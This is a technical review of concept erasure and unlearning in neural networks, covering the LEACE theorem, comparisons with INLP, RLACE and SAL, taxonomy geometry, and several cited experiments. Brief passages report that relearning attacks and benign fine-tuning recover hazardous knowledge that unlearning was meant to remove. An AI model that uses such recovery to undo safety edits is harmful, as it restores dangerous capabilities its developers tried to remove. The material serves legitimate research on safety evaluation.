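# Removing Abstract and Relational Concepts from AI Models

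## What it means to remove a concept cleanly

Concept removal, or concept erasure, means editing a trained AI model, or the vectors it computes while it runs, so that a chosen concept can no longer be read or used. A concept here is a property or relation of inputs or outputs that someone can label in examples, such as whether a biography is about a woman, a word is a noun, or a sentence mentions an animal. Engineers may want to prevent a hiring classifier from using gender. Scientists can delete a concept from a model to study which behaviours change, and developers may want to remove information about making pathogens from a model.

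Removing a concept cleanly means removing it without changing anything else the model knows. Suppose we want a model to lose the concept "animal" but still know about dogs. Much of what it knows about dogs is true of animals in general, such as that they eat, breathe and have parents. Removing this knowledge may damage "dog", but keeping it may allow "animal" to be reconstructed from "dog", "cat" and "horse". Similar doubts arise for intangible concepts, such as justice, and for relations, such as part-of. Few experiments have compared the effects of removing concepts that differ in abstractness, so most of the evidence is indirect.

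### From text to token scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens around it, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in a text about rivers and a text about loans. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

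After the last layer the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Each candidate *y* has its own unembedding vector *u*(*y*), and its score is the inner product of that vector with the final hidden state *h*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*y* | text) = exp(*h* · *u*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*h* · *u*(*y′*)), where the sum runs over all tokens *y′*.

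After the text "He is the", the model is more likely to predict "king" the larger the inner product of *h* with the unembedding vector of "king".

The numbers in a hidden state have no assigned meanings, but they show regularities. In early word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as though gender varied along one line through the space. A line along which a concept varies is called a direction. To test whether hidden states carry a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept's label from a hidden state. A linear probe computes *Wh* + *b*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state *h* plus a constant. Nonlinear probes can detect more complicated patterns.

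The linear representation hypothesis is, informally, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes a hidden state as a sum *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, with one vector for each concept present. Subtracting a concept's vector would always remove the concept if this held without exception, but it does not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts are linear, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version doesn't establish whether a particular concept is linear, so Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity to name the model, layer, concept and data.

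The choice of labels can affect whether a concept is found and removed. One network in the survey learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones in its hidden states were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99%. An eraser also relies on labels, so someone trying to remove "black" might conclude that the network barely held the concept, even though it held the same information in terms of "mine" and "yours".

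Lee and colleagues also distinguish what a probe can read from what the model uses. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear erasure, supports this distinction with an experiment that erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model, one layer at a time. Erasing it at layer 11 harmed BERT's predictions most, although previous work had found that linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers.

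### Three properties behind two words

People call a concept abstract for at least two reasons. "Justice" is abstract because nobody can perceive it. It lacks concreteness, which psychologists measure by asking people to rate words. "Furniture" is abstract compared with "rocking chair" because it is more general, meaning it sits higher in a taxonomy and covers more things. In *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary by 52 scholars, Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing abstractness with abstraction, the process of forming general ideas, because people also form general ideas of things they can perceive.

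Concreteness and specificity overlap only partly, although "abstract" can mean the lack of either. *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) compared concreteness ratings for 13,518 English nouns with the nouns' positions in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Concrete nouns tended to be more specific, but the correlation was only about 0.26 to 0.36, depending on how position was measured. *Specificity ratings for English data* (Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli, 2024) instead used judgments from 531 participants, who saw words four at a time and picked the most and the least specific. The correlation with concreteness was higher, at 0.55, but that still leaves about 70% of the variation in concreteness unexplained.

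Being relational is separate from being abstract. A relational concept, such as capital-of or next, holds between two or more things. Some single nouns are relational too. *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* contrasts "neighbor" and "barrier", which get their meaning from a role in a larger arrangement, with "apple" and "cat", which people define mainly by observable features. Relations can also be visible. In *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024) showed people a fast stream of photographs and asked them to press a key for one target, such as a phone in a basket. The instructions never mentioned "in" or "on", but people still pressed the key by mistake more often for a knife in a cup than for a marker on a garbage can, even though the target contained neither a knife nor a cup.

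It is possible to find each property without the other two:

- "Neurotic" has low concreteness only. On scales from 0 to 1, Ravelli and colleagues report 0.163 for concreteness and 0.8 for specificity, and the word describes one person at a time.
- "Body" has high generality only. Its specificity is 0.195, but its concreteness is 0.994, and it names a thing and no relation.
- Resting on top of something is relational only. People can see it, and it is a narrow kind of support. (No rating study covers it, so its place on the specificity scale is a judgement.)

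In ordinary vocabulary, these properties often occur together. Reilly and colleagues note that abstract words typically involve several interacting elements, such as the agent, the action and the thing acted upon in "cause". They also report that abstract words form looser taxonomies, though Bolognesi, a member of the group, disagrees, citing the chain from Catholicism to Christianity to monotheistic religion to religion. A finding that "abstract" concepts resist removal would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing which property had varied. Each property is also likely to create a different obstacle to removal. A general concept can survive in its child concepts, the narrower categories inside it. A relation may have no vector of its own if the model stores only the things the relation connects. For a concept of low concreteness, the labels may be the problem, because its instances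 vary so much that any sample of examples could miss some of them.

### Four tests of clean removal

An experiment can check whether a removal is clean by asking for four things.

- No leakage: no reader can still extract the concept. The result always depends on the reader, because a concept that defeats every linear probe may be plain to a nonlinear one.
- Little collateral damage: the information and abilities that were meant to stay are still there.
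- A matching change in behaviour: the model's outputs change in the way that losing the concept implies. A model without "animal" should stop grouping dogs with lizards as animals, and should still say that dogs bark.
- No relearning: a little further training does not bring the concept back. Any model can learn new things, so the fair comparison is with a model that never had the concept.

A concept can still affect a model's behaviour after linear classifiers can no longer detect it. *LEACE* includes a test on short biographies labelled by gender and profession. The researchers edited BERT's hidden states until linear classifiers could guess gender no better than chance. The edit only slightly reduced the accuracy of a classifier that predicted profession, from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced bias, which the researchers measured as the difference, across professions, in how often the classifier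 correctly identified women's and men's professions. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited hidden states. This is probably because linear erasure makes the average hidden state of all women equal to that of all men, but doesn't require the averages to match within a profession, such as between female and male nurses. The gap compares people within a profession, so a refitted classifier can use any differences that remain there.

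Experiments on much smaller networks show that reducing leakage can increase collateral damage. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress 16 features into a hidden state of four numbers and then reconstruct them. In one group of networks, they placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions on a single axis, then tried to remove B. They measured detection of B by AUROC, the probability that an input with B ranks above an input without it, where 0.5 is chance. LEACE reduced the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.502 but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440, because A and B shared an axis. Training only the output stage to suppress B reduced the AUROC to 0.504 without changing the error on A.

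The trained network still contained B, even though it looked better when judged only by its outputs. The output stage adds a constant, the bias, to B's score and replaces negative results with zero. Training had lowered the bias so far that almost every output was zero, but the score before the bias was added still rose whenever B was present. When Samanta and colleagues restored only the bias to its old value, detection recovered to 0.820. They also tried a cruder patch that turned negative scores into positive ones. This increased B's output, but the increase was greater for inputs that contained only A. A larger output therefore doesn't prove leakage unless it separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it.

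A model that resists relearning a concept, like one that stays silent about it, may not have had the concept removed cleanly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, that had been edited with various methods to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Versions edited with RMU, a method that distorts the model's hidden states on the target topic, regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. Some other versions regained very little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed, so they failed the test for collateral damage.

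### Where the edit happens

LEACE and similar methods edit hidden states while the model runs. They don't change the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. To cover a whole network, *LEACE* fits an edit at the first layer, applies it, and passes the edited states on before fitting the next, because each edit changes what later layers receive. A developer who controls the running system can keep these edits in place, but someone who has the original weights can run the model without them.

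Unlearning, in the common and loose sense, changes the weights themselves so that the model no longer shows some knowledge or behaviour. The result depends greatly on which weights change. In the small networks above, the stage that produced the hidden state was frozen. When Samanta and colleagues let it train at the same rate as the output stage, B's contribution to the hidden state shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501). A linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511, though more flexible probes could still find traces.

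One drastic option is never to train the model on the material. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers retrained models on removed material and counted the steps until each performed as well on it as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model edited with RMU needed 50 steps. A model that had never seen the material, because its training data was strictly filtered, needed 350, which is roughly the number needed to learn it from scratch. The gap between the two figures measures how much knowledge the RMU weight edit left behind. *DETER* (2026) goes further than filtering. It removes medical documents from the training data, then uses some of them during pretraining to push the model away from the subject. This made medical knowledge harder to instil afterwards than filtering alone did, with limited damage to other abilities.

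Filtering requires knowing which documents contain the thing to be removed, which is difficult even for a song. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) studied how to choose the training passages for an unlearning method when a person asks that a model stop reproducing a song or book. Obvious choices, such as passages with matching text, often gave weak suppression. Choosing passages with the evaluation in mind stopped the requested text almost completely, but it harmed other content and, in some models, general abilities. Abstract and relational concepts are harder to filter than a subject like medicine, which has its own documents. The concept "animal" appears in novels, recipes, statutes and jokes, and the part-of relation appears in nearly all text.

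### Suppressing an output and removing information

A model that doesn't answer questions about a subject may have lost the information or may still contain it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on language models has blurred this difference by using "unlearning" for both. They would use the word only when the edited model is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. They give other names to the other methods called unlearning: making certain outputs less likely, scrambling hidden states so that answers become unreliable, overwriting a fact with another, training the model to refuse, and filtering inputs or outputs while the model runs. By this standard, WMDP, a widely used set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, measures suppression, because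 a low score shows only that the model fails to answer.

Two papers suggest that unlearning often leaves the forgotten content in the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, to find the items specific to a forgotten class, and then strengthens those items as the classifier runs. With most of the methods, the classifier again recognises the class at a high rate. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data that contains none of the target content tends to bring forgotten content back. Ideally, a model retrained without the content would show no such recovery, since it has nothing to recover.

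Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression is often enough, because if the only danger is that users will see certain content, reliably keeping it out of the model's output solves the problem. They also concede that retraining a large model for comparison is usually too expensive, and in that case they ask researchers to state what they use instead. Their guarantee also doesn't imply that the model will produce nothing about a subject. A model retrained without one biography of Stephen King can still describe him from the other pages that mention him.

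The guarantee hardly applies to "animal". The forget set would be every text that involves an animal, and a model trained without those texts would know nothing about dogs either. Yoon and colleagues' reasoning implies that a method is not unlearning if it deliberately keeps an ability learned from the forgotten data. So there is no retrained model to compare with when the request is to remove "animal" and keep "dog", and someone has to write down what the edited model should do. This quickly gets difficult. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has lost the fact that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Removing "animal" raises the same problem for every sentence about vets, zoos and leather.

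## What linear erasure guarantees

It is hard to list everything a model without the concept "animal" should do, but easy to state when no linear probe can read "animal" from its hidden states. *LEACE* (short for "least-squares concept erasure") proves a theorem that gives this condition and derives the smallest edit that meets it.

### Equal class means

Suppose every hidden state *h* has a label *z*, such as "noun" or "verb". A probe's loss measures how bad its predictions of *z* are. A probe that ignores *h* and always gives the same answer may still do fairly well, for instance if most of the words are nouns. Hidden states linearly guard a concept when no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, meaning every loss for which the average of two predictions never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses.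 Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for training classifiers, are both convex.

The theorem states that these three conditions are equivalent:

- The hidden states linearly guard the concept.
- Every class has the same mean hidden state.
- Every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with every label, so neither tends to rise or fall with the other.

The proof that equal means imply guardedness is short. Take any linear probe *Wh* + *b*, and let *μ* be the mean hidden state that all the classes share. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each class, then, the probe's average loss is at least what it would be if every hidden state in the class sat at the class mean:

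E[L(*Wh* + *b*, *z*)] ≥ E[L(*W* E[*h* | *z*] + *b*, *z*)] = E[L(*Wμ* + *b*, *z*)]

Here L is the loss, E is an average over the data, and E[*h* | *z*] is the mean hidden state of class *z*. The expression on the right is the loss of a probe that always outputs *Wμ* + *b*. Some constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear probe.

For the converse, suppose the class means differ. Starting from the best constant guess, a probe can lower its cross-entropy by giving a little weight to the direction in which they differ, so the hidden states do not guard the concept. The link to covariance is a single identity. If *z*ⱼ is 1 for members of class *j* and 0 for everything else, then

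Cov(*h*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) = P(*z* = *j*) · (E[*h*ᵢ | *z* = *j*] − E[*h*ᵢ]),

which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean in coordinate *i*.

The theorem also matters for fairness, because any linear score computed from guarded hidden states has the same average in every class. A linear "surgeon" score, for example, would average the same for women as for men. Decisions based on a cutoff can still differ, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose the members of one class lie at −1, −1 and 2 along some line, and the members of another at 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, yet the rule "negative means the first class" classifies four of the six members correctly. Training a probe with a convex loss would not lead to this rule.

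### The smallest edit

An affine edit, *r*(*h*) = *Ah* + *c*, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant. The constant doesn't affect covariances, so the edited states guard the concept exactly when *A* maps every direction in which the class means differ to zero. With *k* classes there are at most *k* − 1 such directions, so at most one for gender in a two-class dataset and at most 17 for a set of 18 part-of-speech tags.

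Many matrices pass this test, including the one that sends every hidden state to zero. LEACE picks the matrix that moves the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance between *h* and *r*(*h*). It works in three steps:

1. Whiten the data, by subtracting the mean and changing coordinates so that every direction has equal variance and no two directions correlate.
2. Project onto the directions that covary with the concept, to isolate the part that has to go.
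3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from the original hidden state.

Let *K* be the whitening matrix, which is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states, and let *Q* be the projection in step 2. The formula is then

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *K*⁻¹ *Q K* (*h* − *μ*).

Each edited coordinate is a separate regression, which whitening makes easy to solve. The regression approximates the original coordinate as closely as possible using only combinations that have no covariance with the concept. In whitened data the directions are uncorrelated, so the part that covaries with the concept doesn't help reconstruct the rest. The best approximation drops that part and keeps everything else. The same edit is best under any weighting of the coordinates, so nobody has to decide which ones matter most.

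A two-coordinate example shows the benefit of whitening. Two fair coins are each scored +1 or −1. The first coin is *x*₂, the second is the concept *z*, and *x*₁ is their sum. The covariance matrix of (*x*₁, *x*₂) is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and *z* covaries only with *x*₁. The four equally likely hidden states are (2, 1) and (0, −1) when *z* is +1, and (0, 1) and (−2, −1) when *z* is −1. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only along the first axis.

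The obvious edit sets the first coordinate to zero, sending (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (0, *x*₂). This is an orthogonal projection, which moves each point to the nearest point on the line *x*₁ = 0. The mean squared distance moved is the average of *x*₁², which is 2.

For a concept with two classes whose means differ along a direction *s*, the LEACE formula reduces to

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *s* · [*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)] / [*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*s*].

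Here *s* is (1, 0), *μ* is zero and Σ⁻¹ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The numerator is *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the denominator is 1, so LEACE sends (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (*x*₂, *x*₂). The mean squared change is the average of (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², which is 1.

Both edits make the class means equal. LEACE's edit is half as large because *x*₂ carries information about *x*₁ that is unrelated to the concept, and LEACE uses it to restore part of *x*₁. LEACE is an oblique projection: it moves each point parallel to the first axis until it reaches the diagonal, not at right angles to the diagonal. Guardedness determines which direction must be removed but not where the points end up, so an orthogonal projection is usually not the smallest edit.

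LEACE needs labels for fitting, but the fitted edit works on unlabelled text. If the label of every input is also known when the model runs, an even smaller edit is to subtract from each hidden state the difference between its class mean and the overall mean.

### Earlier methods

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction the classifier used, trains a new linear classifier on what remains, and repeats until no such classifier succeeds. They tested it on GloVe, an early set of word vectors, trying to remove the difference between the words most associated with men and those most associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions.

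Two years later, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced RLACE in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. The method trains a projection to maximise a linear predictor's loss while training the predictor to minimise it. On the same kind of word vectors, removing one direction with RLACE reduced accuracy to about 50%, whereas accuracy was still above chance after INLP removed 20.

INLP removes the direction a classifier uses to predict the concept, but linear erasure requires removing the direction in which the class means differ. In the coin example, the best linear predictor of *z* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *z* exactly, so INLP's first round projects out the direction (1, −1). Both coordinates become (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, which still covaries with *z*. The second round removes the only direction left, so every hidden state becomes (0, 0) and all other information is lost along with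 the concept.

Two other methods from 2022 came closer to the theorem. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects out the directions that covary most with the label. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed Mean Projection for two-class concepts, which projects out the difference between the class means. One such projection worked as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbourhoods of other words less. The equal-means theorem explains why both methods work, provided SAL removes all the directions that covary with the label. Neither adjusts for correlations between coordinates, so in the coin example both would choose (0, *x*₂), a change of size 2.

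The difference between methods matters more when a concept has many classes. LEACE erased 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT by removing 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always choosing the most common one. The methods also disagreed about where erasure most harmed BERT's word predictions, which was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE. INLP's result could reflect the loss of many things besides part of speech, because it removed hundreds of dimensions.

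The test on biographies labelled by gender and profession shows the same contrast. Always guessing the commoner gender is right 53.5% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues compared RLACE with INLP on BERT's hidden states:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |

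In the corresponding experiment in *LEACE*, the LEACE method reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close to the same result but took about a hundred times as long. Before LEACE's edit, the gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions correlated strongly with the share of women in each profession (0.867). After the edit, the correlation was 0.392.

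The INLP paper had already noted that gender can remain readable within a single profession. Its remedy was to train each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) finds that conditional leakage, where a concept becomes readable once another attribute is held fixed, persists after LEACE in every encoder tested.

### Erasing part of speech from every layer

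The guarantee from a single edit holds only at the layer where it is applied, since later layers can recompute the concept from the surrounding words. Concept scrubbing, the layer-by-layer procedure described earlier, fits each LEACE edit on hidden states that the previous edits have already changed. INLP would be unusable here because its damage accumulates over the layers until the model produces gibberish.

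The researchers scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. They fitted the edits on about four million automatically tagged tokens and tested on another four million. The table gives the average number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. The "Random" control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. The "Frequency only" predictor uses how common each token is and ignores the context.

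| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

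For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raises the figure from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure leaves it at 0.69. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. That is plausible, since a model will predict badly without information about whether a noun or a verb should come next. Even a perfect removal of this concept would therefore cause some of the increase, and the rest is unintended damage to the model.

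The table cannot fully separate the effect of losing part-of-speech information from collateral damage. SAL removes the same linear information as LEACE but does more harm, so at least its extra 1.51 bits on LLaMA 7B are probably collateral damage. LEACE must cause some too, because three of the four scrubbed Pythia models predict worse than token frequencies alone, and losing part of speech should not make a model worse than one with no context. A likely cause is that the later layers receive hidden states unlike any in training. Random erasure is a weak control for this because it matches the number of directions removed but not how far the hidden states move.

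Oblique projections also caused a practical problem because they can lengthen a vector, which orthogonal projections never do. In the coin example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). Over many layers, this lengthening sometimes made the hidden states grow without limit. The researchers therefore blended the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one wherever the total variance would otherwise have grown. The blend still guards the concept, because both matrices send the same directions to zero.

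### Narrower concepts

Part of speech applies to every word, so erasing it is a severe test. The LEACE researchers asked for experiments on much narrower concepts, with checks that behaviour changes as expected. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) ran such an experiment on small networks they trained from scratch. The networks translated artificial English sentences into Japanese or logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects.

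Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained network for a subnetwork, a subset of its weights that did well on the new sentences. For indirect objects, they found subnetworks with about 91% accuracy on both tasks. Scrubbing all information about where phrases begin and end cut accuracy to almost zero. Scrubbing it only for phrases attached to indirect objects did much less harm, even though the test sentences depended on that structure. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetworks had also learned a shortcut that doesn't use grammar. For subjects, scrubbing the information about phrases attached to direct objects improved accuracy, apparently because the subnetwork had relied too heavily on phrases appearing there.

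They also tested whether the removal damaged other information, by checking whether a probe could still translate individual content words, which requires no grammar. In the full network, the probe's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.8% after they removed phrase boundaries and to 90.0% after they removed dependency labels, which mark a word's grammatical role. In one subnetwork, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%, though results varied by several points between training runs.

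The evidence that the concepts were gone is weaker. After most removals, a linear probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences, and the highest figure was 9.7%. A single wrong word makes a sentence count as a failure, so the probe could still have labelled individual words much better than chance. A linear probe also cannot rule out information stored nonlinearly.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, used the model's own next-word probabilities, rather than a probe, to measure how much an edited hidden state still reveals about whether the next verb should be singular or plural. LEACE removed 78% of this information in GPT-2 and 76% in Llama 2. It removed 57% of the information about grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2, and from 29% to 84% of the information about opinions of a restaurant's food, service, noise or ambience.

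These figures are consistent with the theorem. The softmax that turns scores into probabilities is nonlinear, and Guerner and colleagues evaluated the edit on model-generated text that differed from the text used to fit it. They could not tell whether the remaining information came from nonlinear encoding or from other features that correlate with the concept. Erasing either of the two grammatical concepts preserved at least 95% of the other information about the next word, but erasing restaurant opinions preserved only 60 to 84%. The opinion tests used different texts and added prompts such as "The food was", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept.

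### When removing a steering direction is LEACE

Many developers already remove concepts with a simpler method that comes from steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states as it runs. They compute the difference between the mean hidden state with a concept and the mean without it, scale this difference to length one, and call it the steering vector *s*. To remove the concept, they subtract each hidden state's component along it:

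*f*(*h*) = *h* − ⟨*h*, *s*⟩ *s*, where ⟨*h*, *s*⟩ is the inner product.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this equals LEACE when the hidden states have mean zero and identity covariance. The whitening matrix then changes nothing, and the covariance between hidden state and label points along the difference of means, so LEACE's formula reduces to the one above.

Hidden states in real models are not white, but the two edits can agree without full whiteness. For centred data, the two-class formula shows that they agree whenever the component along *s* is uncorrelated with every direction perpendicular to *s*. In the coin example it is correlated, and ordinary steering removal changes the data twice as much as LEACE does. Skipping the whitening therefore causes collateral damage, but the concept still becomes linearly unreadable because ordinary steering removal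 is the same projection as Mean Projection.

Gaintseva and colleagues studied this damage in SDXL, an image generator that they edited to draw motorcycles instead of horses. They compared ordinary steering with the whitened version, in both cases subtracting twice the usual amount, which flips a concept instead of erasing it. They then measured how far images of other things drifted from the unedited model's, using a standard distance between sets of images. Whitening reduced the distance from 42.7 to 25.2 for cows and from 28.6 to 20.8 for dogs, but increased it slightly for legislators, from 24.6 to 28.2. In this case, whitening mostly protected concepts close to the one being changed.

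An affine edit can often be merged into the weights of the layer before it. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and a developer can release it without releasing the unedited weights.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only linear readers. If one class has values −1 and 1 and another has −2 and 2, their means are equal, but squaring the values separates the classes perfectly. In the word-vector experiments, small nonlinear networks still identified gender with 85% accuracy after INLP and over 90% after RLACE. The LEACE researchers conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) finds that LEACE slows learning in nonlinear networks trained on the edited data, while a quadratic version can backfire.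 *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a nonlinear eraser with guarantees, under stated conditions on the whole population of data.

The theorem also applies only to the distribution on which the edit was fitted. Class means that are equal in one sample will differ slightly in the next and may differ a lot in another kind of text. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) confirms that guardedness on the fitting data does not transfer perfectly to new data, even when both come from the same source.

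Finally, LEACE equalises the means of the classes that the labels define. The biographies came with a gender label for each person, and an automatic tagger could supply parts of speech. It is less clear which sentences should count as examples of "justice", or whether a recipe for chicken soup is about an animal. If the labels miss some uses of a concept, the hidden states for those uses are left out of the right class mean, and erasure can look perfect even though a probe trained on better labels still detects the concept. Graded labels, such as ratings of how just an act is, avoid forcing a yes or no, but with them the guarantee covers only squared error instead of every convex loss.

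## How models encode taxonomies

Linear erasure uses labels for one concept at a time and ignores how concepts relate to one another. Those relations matter when erasing a general concept such as "animal", because the hidden states that encode it also encode narrower concepts such as "mammal", "dog" and "spaniel". How much the edit disturbs these narrower concepts depends on how the model arranges the vectors of parent and child concepts.

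Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the vector for a child concept is its parent's vector plus a second vector perpendicular to it. "Mammal" would be "animal" plus whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals. Their account covers only the last step of a language model, where the final hidden state is multiplied by the unembedding vectors.

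### Which vectors count as perpendicular

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates, and the model's predictions leave these open. Multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix *A* and every final hidden state by the inverse of its transpose, and each inner product stays the same:

(*A*⁻ᵀ*h*) · (*A u*(*y*)) = *h* · *u*(*y*)

The model then assigns the same probabilities as before, but the angles between unembedding vectors have changed. Subtracting the same vector from every unembedding vector doesn't affect the probabilities either, because it shifts every token's score by the same amount.

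Park and colleagues pick coordinates in which two concepts are perpendicular if the model can vary them independently. It can switch a word from French to English without changing whether the word refers to a man or a woman, so language and gender should be perpendicular. They call the inner product in these coordinates the causal inner product, and they estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

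*g*(*y*) = Cov(*u*)^(−1/2) (*u*(*y*) − E[*u*])

Here E[*u*] and Cov(*u*) are the mean and covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. LEACE instead whitens hidden states, using their own covariance, so two directions that are perpendicular in one set of coordinates may not be perpendicular in the other.

### Why a parent is perpendicular to its children's differences

Matched words such as "king" and "queen" give a direction for gender, but "dog" has no such match that would give a direction for "animal". Park and colleagues therefore start from the set of tokens that name animals. One concept is a child of another if all of its tokens are also in the other's set, so "mammal" is a child of "animal".

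They then say that adding a vector *a* for "animal" to the hidden state should make animal tokens more likely. It should not affect concepts that can vary independently of "animal", or any contrast between kinds of animal, such as mammal versus bird. If adding *a* also favoured mammals over birds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

This requirement settles most of the geometry. Adding *a* raises the score of each token *y* by *a* · *g*(*y*). It therefore changes the log odds of "dog" against "robin", which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, by

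*a* · (*g*(dog) − *g*(robin)).

The change is zero only if the two tokens have the same inner product with *a*. The same argument applies to every pair of animal tokens and every pair of other tokens, so all animals share one value and everything else shares a lower one. A suitable choice of origin makes the lower value zero. The gap between the two values gives the vector a natural length, which is needed to add and subtract concepts because a direction alone has no length.

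Now let *m* and *b* be the vectors for "mammal" and "bird". Adding *m* − *b* makes mammals more likely relative to birds. Under the causal inner product, a vector that leaves this contrast alone must be perpendicular to *m* − *b*. Since *a* has to leave it alone,

*a* · (*m* − *b*) = 0.

The difference between child and parent, *m* − *a*, contrasts mammals with all other animals. This is another contrast inside "animal", so the same reasoning gives

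*a* · (*m* − *a*) = 0.

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of *m* is the squared length of *a* plus that of *m* − *a*, so a child's vector is longer than its parent's. Successive steps down the taxonomy, such as from "organism" to "animal" and from "animal" to "mammal", are also perpendicular to each other.

Models encode a category with several values as a shape that Park and colleagues call a polytope, with one corner for each value. "Mammal", "bird" and "fish" form a triangle, and the "animal" vector is perpendicular to it. The three points can't lie on one line if the model can set their probabilities freely, because moving along that line to make fish more likely would also change the odds of mammals against birds.

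All of this depends on such vectors existing. Training is unlikely to produce them exactly, so Park and colleagues expect animal tokens to scatter a little around their shared value.

### Tests on WordNet

To see how close real models come, Park and colleagues took categories from WordNet and kept those with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. For each one they looked for a direction along which the category's words have a high average and little spread:

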